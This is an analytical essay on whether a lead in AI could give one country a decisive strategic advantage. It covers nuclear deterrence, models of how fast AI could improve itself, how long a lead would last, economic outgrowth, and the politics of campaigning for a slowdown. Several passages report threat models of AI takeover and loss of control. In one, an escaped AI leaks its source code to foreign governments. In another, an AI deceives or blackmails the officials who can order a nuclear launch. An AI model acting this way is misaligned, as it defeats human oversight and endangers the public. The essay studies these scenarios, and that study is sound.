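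The ability to launch a strike might benefit the United States even if it never launched one. Chinese leaders might give in to threats if they thought a strike would succeed. But they would be just as unsure as the president about whether it would work, and they could refuse.

### If the defender has no time to adapt

Most of these countermeasures take time, and a fast intelligence explosion might not leave any. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's assessment that missile submarines will probably remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. If AI made research ten times as fast, 20 years of progress in tracking submarines would take two, and replacing a submarine fleet takes much longer than that.

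In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could change the nuclear balance that has held since the late 1950s. In his longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he says that AI-assisted research could make a nuclear counterforce strike practical. In his view, a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

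Winter-Levy agrees that a fast enough change could create a dangerous period in which one side gained new abilities before the other had adapted. But he expects armed forces to need time to test the technology, rewrite their plans and train people to use it. The faster they tried to act, the less testing they could do, with stakes as high as they have ever been.

The national security case for slowing AI depends on an advantage that arrives suddenly and can defeat nuclear weapons. Methods that could arrive suddenly, such as better analysis of satellite images or superhuman hacking, would probably leave some weapons intact. Sensors throughout the ocean or a continent-wide missile shield might counter more of them, but a rival would have years to notice them being built. A sudden advantage that defeats nuclear weapons looks most plausible if software alone can provide it, or if robots can build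 the hardware much faster than any industry has before.

### Methods that nobody has thought of

A superintelligence might disarm a rival in a way that no human can foresee. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include "unknown unknowns" among their possible superweapons, and note that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

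Fearon compares this kind of reasoning to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, someone can answer any proposed countermeasure by imagining an AI that defeats it. He suggests looking for limits on what an AI could do instead. For example, if a general chooses a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AI can't predict the choice because it lacks the information it would need.

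Fearon also says that if AGI did bring godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, since people couldn't trust even their own government with them. He says the only rational response would be to stop AGI development everywhere, by force if necessary. Fearon rejects the premise, but Katzke and Futerman think a very similar conclusion follows from it.

The Rutherford example shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is possible, but not that a particular surprise is likely. Fearon and Winter-Levy give good reasons to doubt the methods proposed so far for overcoming deterrence. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a superintelligence would find a method no one has proposed.

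### Getting around the deterrent

Superintelligence might also make nuclear weapons less relevant without destroying any. For example, the leader's economy might grow so fast that the leader could buy or pressure everyone else into obedience. Winter-Levy replies that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's but still can't make it do things it strongly opposes.

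But China would hardly want to be in North Korea's position. A nuclear threat is believable when a country's survival is at stake, but much less so in a dispute over a trade agreement or a distant ally. A state with superintelligence could win a long series of such disputes, none of them worth a nuclear war. China might end up safe from invasion but with little influence beyond its borders. Its rival would still lack a decisive strategic advantage, though Chinese leaders might see little difference.

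Persuasion is harder to dismiss, because an attacker might only need to deceive, blackmail or win over the few people who can order a nuclear launch. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could do this, but adds that nuclear weapons might then be the least of anyone's worries. He thinks it fanciful, though, that an AI could convince a huge majority of people of whatever its owner chose, and Weisiger expects people who suspect foreign propaganda to become more stubborn.

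### The danger of a mistaken belief

Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, leaders might believe that one could. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that decision-makers' expectations of the technology matter more for stability than how close it really is. Fearon doubts that a leader would plan a first strike in peacetime. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

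Horowitz, who writes about algorithms for specific tasks rather than AGI, thinks a country that is confident it can retaliate has little reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A country that has lost this confidence may prepare to launch as soon as its sensors detect an attack, or let junior commanders decide whether to launch. It may also build more warheads, which its rival will notice. These steps could restore deterrence but make an accidental war more likely.

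Lalwani therefore wants officials to be careful about how they describe the race for AI, because other countries may respond to talk of a coming wonder weapon even if it is never built.

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. A government that expected to lose its missiles within minutes might not want to leave that decision to a person who could hesitate.

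## Why do AI safety researchers disagree about whether a lead would become decisive?

Fearon and Winter-Levy doubt that AI would be decisive because of how hard it is to disarm a nuclear power. Researchers who work on AI safety disagree about the premise too, but mostly over what would happen before anyone planned such an attack. Their dispute comes down to four questions:

- How fast would AI improve itself?
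- How long would the leader stay ahead?
- How quickly would better AI turn into economic and military power?
- Would a state hold that power, or would the AI?

A researcher can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may still think spies would wipe out the leader's advantage, and someone who thinks superintelligence could overpower every army may doubt that any government would control it.

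Mateusz separates two claims that people often treat as one. The theoretical claim is that some possible AI system would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The practical claim is that the United States could build such a system in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. Most of the dispute is about the practical claim, which is the only one Mateusz argues against.

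### How fast would AI improve itself?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or longer. He thought a fast takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, because the takeoff would be over before a second project reached the same stage.

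The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Rendall and colleagues say may be among the strongest pieces on that side. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places him with the sceptics who think the arguments for an explosion rest on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures.

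How much this matters is clear from a model that several researchers have borrowed from economics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out. Let A be how efficiently AI uses computing power, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Then

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant. λ describes how much more research a larger workforce does, and it is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 23%, and progress keeps accelerating. If the values are swapped, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 19%, and progress slows even though AI does all the research. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for a fully automated laboratory, because none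 exists.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, makes a related distinction between feedback loops and "self-sustaining acceleration". A technology has a feedback loop when its output today helps to improve it tomorrow, and AI has had feedback loops for a long time. Self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs, is much rarer. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some people treat the full automation of AI research as enough to produce it, but the example above shows why it might not be.

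Even if λ is larger than β, progress takes time, because an AI system has to design and train its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. In the standard economic model, any growth faster than exponential heads towards infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that once the model includes separate generations, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large each improvement is.

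He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and after four years the speed is infinite. But suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. Computers are then 32 times as fast after four years, and get 16 times faster each year after that. This is still very fast, but it is exponential growth, so a rival growing at the same rate would stay the same number of months behind.

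Ord thinks a minimum cycle time of this kind is likely. Improving the main training of a model takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the best chips takes decades. Some cycles take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software around it, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. In an explosion he considers plausible, growth speeds up as machines replace human researchers, then settles at a high, steady rate, and finally levels off. Intelligence might level off well below the highest possible level, for instance because the AI lacked data on important subjects.

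Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. But if the leader's AI then levelled off, a rival could catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure progress. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on Elo, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Two people can therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether AI is accelerating. Ord also points out that monthly growth rising from 10% to 20% to 30% would not show that progress was heading towards infinity.

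He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would be a more useful test. If generation times fell steadily as AI took over the work, the case made by sceptics like Thorstad would be seriously weakened. If they stopped falling at several months, a takeoff lasting days would look much less likely.

No one seems to have surveyed AI safety researchers on whether a lead would become decisive. The 2023 survey of AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite covered something close to the speed of takeoff. More than half of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast. So more than a few enthusiasts expect very fast progress. But the question was about technology as a whole, and an expert could expect rapid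 progress without expecting one country to keep a lead.

### Has the acceleration begun?

AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote their own code in its early years, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and now use agents that can write and edit entire files. It warns that people might be more likely to lose control of AI systems if those systems could fully build their successors.

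The amount of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much faster research has become, though. In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. This seems to conflict with Amodei's claim that month that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, but both could be true if the pace of progress had less than doubled, or had doubled too recently to count as sustained. Anthropic was also judging its own work, and outsiders can do little to check it.

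*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers one explanation of how AI could do so much work yet speed up research so little. It compares an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples but can reach only the low ones. Several well-known researchers have observed that agents can now contribute to frontier research by themselves, but only on the easier problems. If that is right, a company might give agents most of its tasks and still advance only as fast as its people could do the difficult ones. More capable agents would change this, and agents have been improving quickly.

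*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models whether AI progress will accelerate. Two of the economists who worked on it are at METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI. In a July note, they wrote that capabilities had grown rapidly for five years and that they wanted to know whether to expect an acceleration (METR, 2026), so they still treated the question as open just after modelling it.

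The strongest evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration would be a company whose progress kept speeding up while its staff and computing power stayed the same. Faster progress alone would not be enough, because companies are also buying more chips and hiring more researchers. If a company automated nearly all of its research and still advanced no faster than before, that would be the strongest evidence against such an acceleration. Neither has happened yet. The present evidence fits a slow takeoff somewhat better than a fast one, but it is also what one would expect to see shortly before a fast one.

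### How long would a lead last?

Some researchers think that a decisive strategic advantage does not require a fast takeoff. Kaj Sotala argued this in a 2016 blog post, *Decisive strategic advantage without a hard takeoff*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued the same in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). His main argument is that a lead of a given number of months should matter more when technology is advancing faster, because more is invented in that time.

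Suppose China is four months behind the United States when American AI takes over AI research and makes it go ten times as fast. By the time Chinese AI reaches the same point four months later, the United States has made as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. If Chinese research then also goes ten times as fast, China remains four months behind, but the gap in progress is ten times as large as it was at the start.

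A three-year lead may still not be enough. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's victory in the 1991 Gulf War to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Research would have to go 60 times as fast for a four-month lead to equal 20 years.

It might also be hard to make all of the work go faster. Engineers need to run experiments, wait for training to finish and build physical equipment. If some of the work stays at the old pace while the rest goes ten times as fast, the lead is worth much less:

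| Share of the work that stays at the old pace | Overall speed | What a four-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 40 months |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 21 months |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 14 months |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 7 months |

Slowing down a tenth of the work roughly halves the lead. Sceptics about takeoff therefore emphasise bottlenecks, and their opponents need to show more than that AI can think very quickly.

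Theft could remove most of the remaining lead. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any advantage "ephemeral", citing Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who discussed the subject with the journalist Ezra Klein in August 2026. In the example, if Chinese spies stole a one-month-old copy of the American model, the gap would fall from 40 months of progress to ten. If they stole the current model, the software gap would disappear.

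But stealing a model does not provide the chips to run it. If China had fewer chips and could make research go only five times as fast, while the United States made it go ten times as fast, the United States would gain five months of progress on China every month and be 20 months ahead again after four months. China would have to keep stealing models to stay level. A lead in chips may therefore last longer than a lead in models, which helps explain why Aschenbrenner and Amodei care so much about export controls.

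Competitors can also catch up without stealing anything. Anyone can download open-weight models, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, reported in May 2026 that the best of them had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. The gap on its index of general capability was eight points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag between open-weight and closed models varies with the task. In a newer result, from 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind. A longer lag in cyber capabilities would matter more to this dispute,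 because a cyberattack is among the few ways a lead in software could quickly become a military advantage.

These figures make a lead of several years look unlikely at present, but they compare only models that companies have released. A company that kept its best system for internal research could be further ahead than outsiders knew. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in capability. If progress became ten times as fast and open-weight models stayed four months behind, Epoch AI would still report a four-month lag, but the gap would be about 80 points instead of eight. A gap that grew in points while the lag in months held steady would support Kokotajlo, whereas one that stayed small in points as AI took over more research would support Toner.

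AI companies' secrets could also become easier or harder to protect. Once AI did nearly all the research, few people would need to know the secrets, so foreign spies would have fewer people to recruit. The leader might also have the best AI for stopping hackers. But an AI that had escaped its owner's control could give the secrets away. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, promising to help them dominate the world.

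In *Against Aschenbrenner*, which he wrote before *The Manhattan Trap*, his paper with Katzke, Futerman gives a different reason to doubt that anyone would benefit from a decisive lead. He argues that a rival nuclear power might well attack before its deterrent failed. If states understood this, they might come to see AGI as "a race that can never be won".

He also suspected that the race existed partly because people believed in it. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War it feared a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. If AGI cost ten or a hundred times as much as Aschenbrenner expected, perhaps only an enormous government programme could build it, and a government would pay for one only if it was already convinced that national survival was at stake.

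This is a good reason to doubt that a state could safely pursue a decisive strategic advantage. But it doesn't show that a lead would fail to be decisive if nobody interfered. Futerman's argument even relies on rivals believing that a lead would be decisive, as does his later work with Katzke.

### How quickly would better AI become power?

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that technologies with many uses change armed forces profoundly but slowly, after spreading through the wider economy. Countries with a broad industrial base in the technology benefit most, and these are not necessarily the countries that invented it. Armies could not make much use of electricity until there were factories to make the equipment and technicians to maintain it. If AI follows this pattern, a four-month lead in the laboratory will matter far less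 than differences in industry and education that have built up over decades.

One objection is that a superintelligence, unlike electricity, could help install itself. It might redesign a factory, write the manuals and direct the workers through headsets, which might shrink the delay from decades to years. How far it would shrink is perhaps the hardest part of the dispute to judge from existing evidence. Ding and Dafoe's view would look weaker if armed forces and manufacturers began using each new AI capability within months, and stronger if they kept changing at their usual pace while the models continued to improve rapidly.

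Suppose, in the earlier example, that AI makes research ten times as fast but factories only twice as fast. After four months, the United States has done 40 months' worth of research but only eight months' worth of building. A weapon that used to take two years to produce would still take one, giving China a year to steal the design, prepare a defence or attack the factory.

Mateusz argues that even a vast technological gap does not automatically let one society impose its values on another. His example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants, perhaps a few hundred at most, have Stone Age technology and drive away outsiders. No industrial country has managed to change how they live by means it would consider morally acceptable, though Mateusz concedes that nobody has much to gain from trying. The example supports his narrow point, but it is weak evidence about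 China, where there would be far more worth fighting over.

The most detailed argument that a lead could become decisive without a war is in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson. He asks whether the leading country's economy could grow until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. When two economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change. But AGI might let a country turn output into more workers, which produce more output, so that growth itself gets faster as the economy gets bigger. Davidson uses the equation

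Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y is output, Y₀ is its starting level and k is a constant. If one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, the larger bloc's output heads towards infinity first. By the time it is 90% of the way to that date, it has about 86% of world output, and at 99% of the way it has about 98%.

Davidson expects trade to make this harder. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a country could reach that share, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

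The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) makes a similar comparison, describing how industrial countries pulled away from the rest of the world. It notes that some nations already have clear leads in AI and describes the Trump administration's work as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance". It proposes to establish this dominance partly through technology exports, whereas Davidson thinks a country would need to do nearly the opposite to outgrow everyone else.

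Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to his own argument is that technology spreads, because others can copy what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, even a graph of its performance made it easier for others to build something similar. Physical products such as chips and robots are even harder to keep secret, because a buyer can take them apart.

He also expects much of the new industry to be outside the country that leads in AI. An American superintelligence would be most profitable where it could work with existing factories and workers, and most of those are abroad. It might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots would then come from Germany too. American companies would compete for this business, and the US government could stop them only by making its own citizens poorer.

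Davidson therefore tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export controls against authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to block trade in technology. Both would take years of deliberate policy, so reaching AGI first would not be enough by itself.

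Ord's work on generation times gives another reason to doubt that a lead would become decisive. In Davidson's equation, the leader's share approaches 100% only because growth keeps accelerating. If factories and robots could not reproduce faster than some minimum time, growth would settle at a high but steady rate. The two blocs' shares would then stop changing, and the larger bloc might have 80% of the world economy, which might not be enough to dominate a rival with nuclear weapons. Davidson thinks physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks, so the larger bloc might get very far ahead before the shares stopped changing.

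Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. If they are right, faster growth would not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, and those who expect one would have to base their case on a more direct military advantage.

### Would a state hold the power?

Some of the people most alarmed by superintelligence reject the idea that a country could win with it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit that focuses mainly on the risk of catastrophe and extinction from advanced AI. In the MIRI research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe losing control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and think human extinction would probably follow.

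Barnett and Scher expect AI to surpass people at everything that matters strategically, but they do not assume that a country with a lead in AI would dominate others. For an American national project of the kind Aschenbrenner wants to succeed, they argue, it would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, stop terrorists from getting the technology, overcome any limits in hardware or software, and build a system that did what its makers intended. Its leaders would also have to refrain from seizing power at home. Barnett and Scher list turning the lead into a decisive advantage over other countries as a further difficulty, and how the project might do this is one of their open research questions.

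Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, are blunter in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods to be powerful enough to defeat humanity, whichever country builds it. On their view, whether it could get past China's nuclear deterrent is irrelevant. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

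Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion in *Keep the Future Human*, writing that AGI "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it". Only part of his argument depends on the AI having the wrong goals. He also argues that a system working hundreds of times faster than its owners would have to make most decisions before they could understand them, and that people would hand over more authority to avoid falling behind. A government might then nominally command the most powerful force in the world with little idea what that force was doing.

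These writers think the premise's boldest assumption is that someone would hold the advantage, since a state that loses control of its AI gains nothing. Mateusz points out that an AI might be capable of taking over or badly destabilising civilisation without being able to shift the balance of power reliably in one country's favour. For example, an AI could cause a catastrophe by wrecking the world's power grids without giving the United States control over China.

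How dangerous researchers think AI is does not reliably predict whether they think a lead would become decisive. Yudkowsky and Soares fear superintelligence far more than Aschenbrenner does, but he thinks a country could use it to dominate the world and they do not.

Evidence about whether AI can be controlled could change their minds in either direction. If engineers found methods of control that worked even on systems much more intelligent than the people testing them, Barnett and Scher would have less reason to expect extinction and more reason to think that whoever built superintelligence first could use it against everyone else. If systems kept breaking their developers' rules as they became more capable, Aschenbrenner would find it harder to argue that an American victory would leave Americans in charge. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance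 that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

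## Should the case for slowing AI rely on this premise?

Campaigners who want governments to slow AI have to decide what to tell them before anyone knows whether a lead would be decisive. They need to consider how officials would react to the premise as well as whether it is true, because even a true claim can push officials into a race. A false claim can hold officials back for a while, but repeating a claim one thinks false would be dishonest, and a treaty that rested on it could collapse when officials found out. Campaigners who believe the premise, or give it an even chance, can still choose whether to build their case on it.

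### The valley of doom

Futerman worries about officials who accept half of the argument. He imagines a curve of how safe the world is as the US government becomes more "awake" to superintelligence. At first, officials barely think about it, and AI might still slow down because voters are angry about their jobs or a few politicians fear extinction. Further along, officials realise that superintelligence could bring a decisive strategic advantage, and they see China as the threat. They then put national survival above voters' complaints, see restraint as surrender, and race, which takes the curve into the "valley of doom". Safety rises again, to its highest point, only when officials also understand how dangerous their own project would be.

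*The Manhattan Trap* begins with the premise that advanced AI would give a country a decisive strategic advantage. An official who stops listening there has heard Aschenbrenner's case for racing. The later steps, about war, loss of control and coups, are less welcome and take longer to explain, and campaigners can't control how much of the argument a briefing note includes.

Futerman thinks the decision to wake the government should depend on the chance of getting it all the way across, and on how safe the world would be if it stayed asleep. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 50% with a sleeping government, 20% with one stuck in the valley and 90% with one that gets across. If q is the chance of getting across, waking the government is worthwhile when

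90q + 20(1 − q) > 50, or q > 3/7

So the campaigner would need a chance of about 43%. If the sleeping government had only a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe, a 14% chance would be enough. People who think the present course is nearly hopeless therefore have more reason to risk relying on the premise than people who think ordinary regulation might work.

Futerman admits that "awake" is a confused idea. It combines knowing that superintelligence is possible, treating it as a priority, appreciating what a decisive strategic advantage would mean, and seeing an existential threat somewhere. These can develop separately, so a campaigner might be able to make officials more afraid of the AI without making them more excited about what it could do to China. The curve is also Futerman's judgement about American politics, and nobody has measured it.

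### The Baruch Plan

Nathan Sears's research gives the valley some historical support. In his dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to humanity. His cases were atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. He concluded that joint action fails when states put national security ahead of the security of humanity. The stability of the balance of power, the wishes of influential groups at home, and leaders' beliefs about the threat all affect which one states put first.

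Anyone who accepts the premise of a decisive strategic advantage expects the balance of power to collapse, so the premise worsens the first condition almost by definition. An argument that relies on this premise may therefore defeat itself, even when the person making it wants cooperation.

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for atomic energy to a United Nations commission. He opened by describing "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*). Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining onwards, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first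 ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls. The Americans tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

Both governments understood what the bomb could do, but neither would be the first to make itself vulnerable. The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning for Aschenbrenner in particular, because he wants the United States to offer China a deal on safety once American victory is certain. The plan was that kind of offer, made by a country with a nuclear monopoly to a rival that had to trust it.

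It is less clear that the way officials talked about security caused the failure. Stalin was already building a bomb and didn't want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, so the plan might have failed however anyone had described it. Concern for humanity had more influence on the Biological Weapons Convention, and governments did agree to ban the weapons. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it, which suggests that concern for humanity may help countries reach an agreement without making them keep it.

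Security institutions can also resist evidence that gets in the way of their plans. Futerman gives the example of nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. He says the American national security establishment consistently favoured the view that this was implausible. If a race to superintelligence became official policy, researchers who warned about losing control might meet similar resistance, though national security officials have been fairly receptive to them so far.

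### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Governments have sometimes limited a military technology for purely national reasons, without needing to care about humanity as a whole. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would make both countries less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through them. Kosygin was indignant at the idea that defending one's own people could be wrong. Five years later, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each site. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site per country.

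This is Futerman's best evidence that a security establishment can reason its way to restraint. It also shows that such reasoning can take years and can change an opponent's mind. But each government expected the other to overwhelm any missile shield with more missiles, so neither would gain much by racing. They did not think that the first to build a shield would rule the world. The treaty therefore supports the argument that a race would be futile, while the premise is nearly the opposite, that somebody could win.

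Katzke and Futerman can answer that a race to superintelligence would also be futile, because the winner would probably lose control of the superintelligence and not survive. This is harder to demonstrate than the futility of a missile shield, since an engineer could calculate how many extra warheads would defeat a given shield, but even researchers who study loss of control dispute how likely it is.

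Cheating was also slow and visible. American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983, before it was finished. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty and took it down. Even with the radar in service, the United States could have retaliated against an attack. If AI can give a decisive strategic advantage, a country that discovers cheating late might already have lost everything. For this reason, Futerman wants people who favour slowing AI to make verification an absolute priority. A treaty that both sides can check needs less trust and would be useful whether officials feared China, the AI or both.

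A country that restrains itself for national reasons can stop when those reasons change. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after 30 years, saying that it needed defences against missiles from smaller hostile states.

### Is China in the race?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, as concluding that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly describes the real race to AGI as one between mostly American companies.

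Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples of tech companies citing competition with China to seek government money or lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. OpenAI's submission on the 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

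People with something to sell are sometimes right, so none of this proves the story false. Chinese leaders' actions are better evidence. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses mainly on the economy and an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention "general artificial intelligence", but commits the government only to exploring ways of developing it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project would require.

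Some Chinese companies do want AGI, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, but they seem to have less money to pursue it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, though this comparison leaves out what a large company like Alibaba can spend from its own revenue. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute in Beijing, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

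The article's writer worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the research behind it, so the article doesn't independently confirm his view. Public plans also wouldn't reveal a secret project. But Rendall and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, and add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. A Chinese commitment to superintelligence on the scale that Aschenbrenner feared would probably have left more evidence by now. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) still describes two races, one between a handful of companies and another between the superpowers, both "barely controlled".

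If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, campaigners who use the premise could help to start the race they want to prevent. The effect may already be visible. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the first line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes a common claim by advocates of racing that China would race whatever the United States did, so diplomacy has nothing to offer. The Chinese documents are evidence against this claim as a description of the present, but we can't infer from them how China would react to an American breakthrough. If the race is mainly between American companies, though, American law could slow much of it without a treaty, and campaigners wouldn't need to persuade anyone that the winner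 would rule the world.

### Will officials reach the premise anyway?

A good reply to this caution is that as AI keeps improving, officials will eventually wonder whether it could make one country dominant. In exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, participants argued about first-mover advantage as soon as they had a scenario. If officials discuss the idea only with people selling chips or weapons, they will hear what a country could gain and nothing about the dangers.

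The Biden administration's record gives this reply some support. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, three ideas became popular in American policy circles: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. Officials used these ideas to justify slowing China down by denying it advanced chips, but did not conclude that the United States should slow down too. This looks very much like the valley, although concern about China had other sources, and the first sweeping chip controls came a month before ChatGPT.

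After the administration changed, Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, the administration's AI "czar" at the time, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Belief in the premise had spread within one administration and declined in the next, so officials don't inevitably adopt it and keep believing it.

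Futerman makes the related point that people have to construct security doctrines and argue for them. He credits the anti-nuclear movement with helping to create the taboo on using nuclear weapons, and neoconservative writers with helping to bring about the invasion of Iraq despite protests from foreign policy realists. On this view, the argument for restraint could persuade officials, but it would need much more practical detail than anyone has given it so far.

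A campaigner can warn about the consequences of the premise without asserting that it is true. If an official already believes that superintelligence will decide who rules the world, the campaigner can argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous. Katzke and Futerman present their own argument this way. There is little reason to bring up world domination with an official who thinks of AI as another useful technology. The two audiences are hard to keep apart, since officials read the same articles, but a conditional argument should do less harm than a campaign to convince the whole government of the premise.

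### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This roughly fits Futerman's valley, since a body with a security mandate began to take AGI seriously and recommended acceleration. But the commission only advises Congress, so its recommendation is better evidence of the mood in Washington than of what the government would do.

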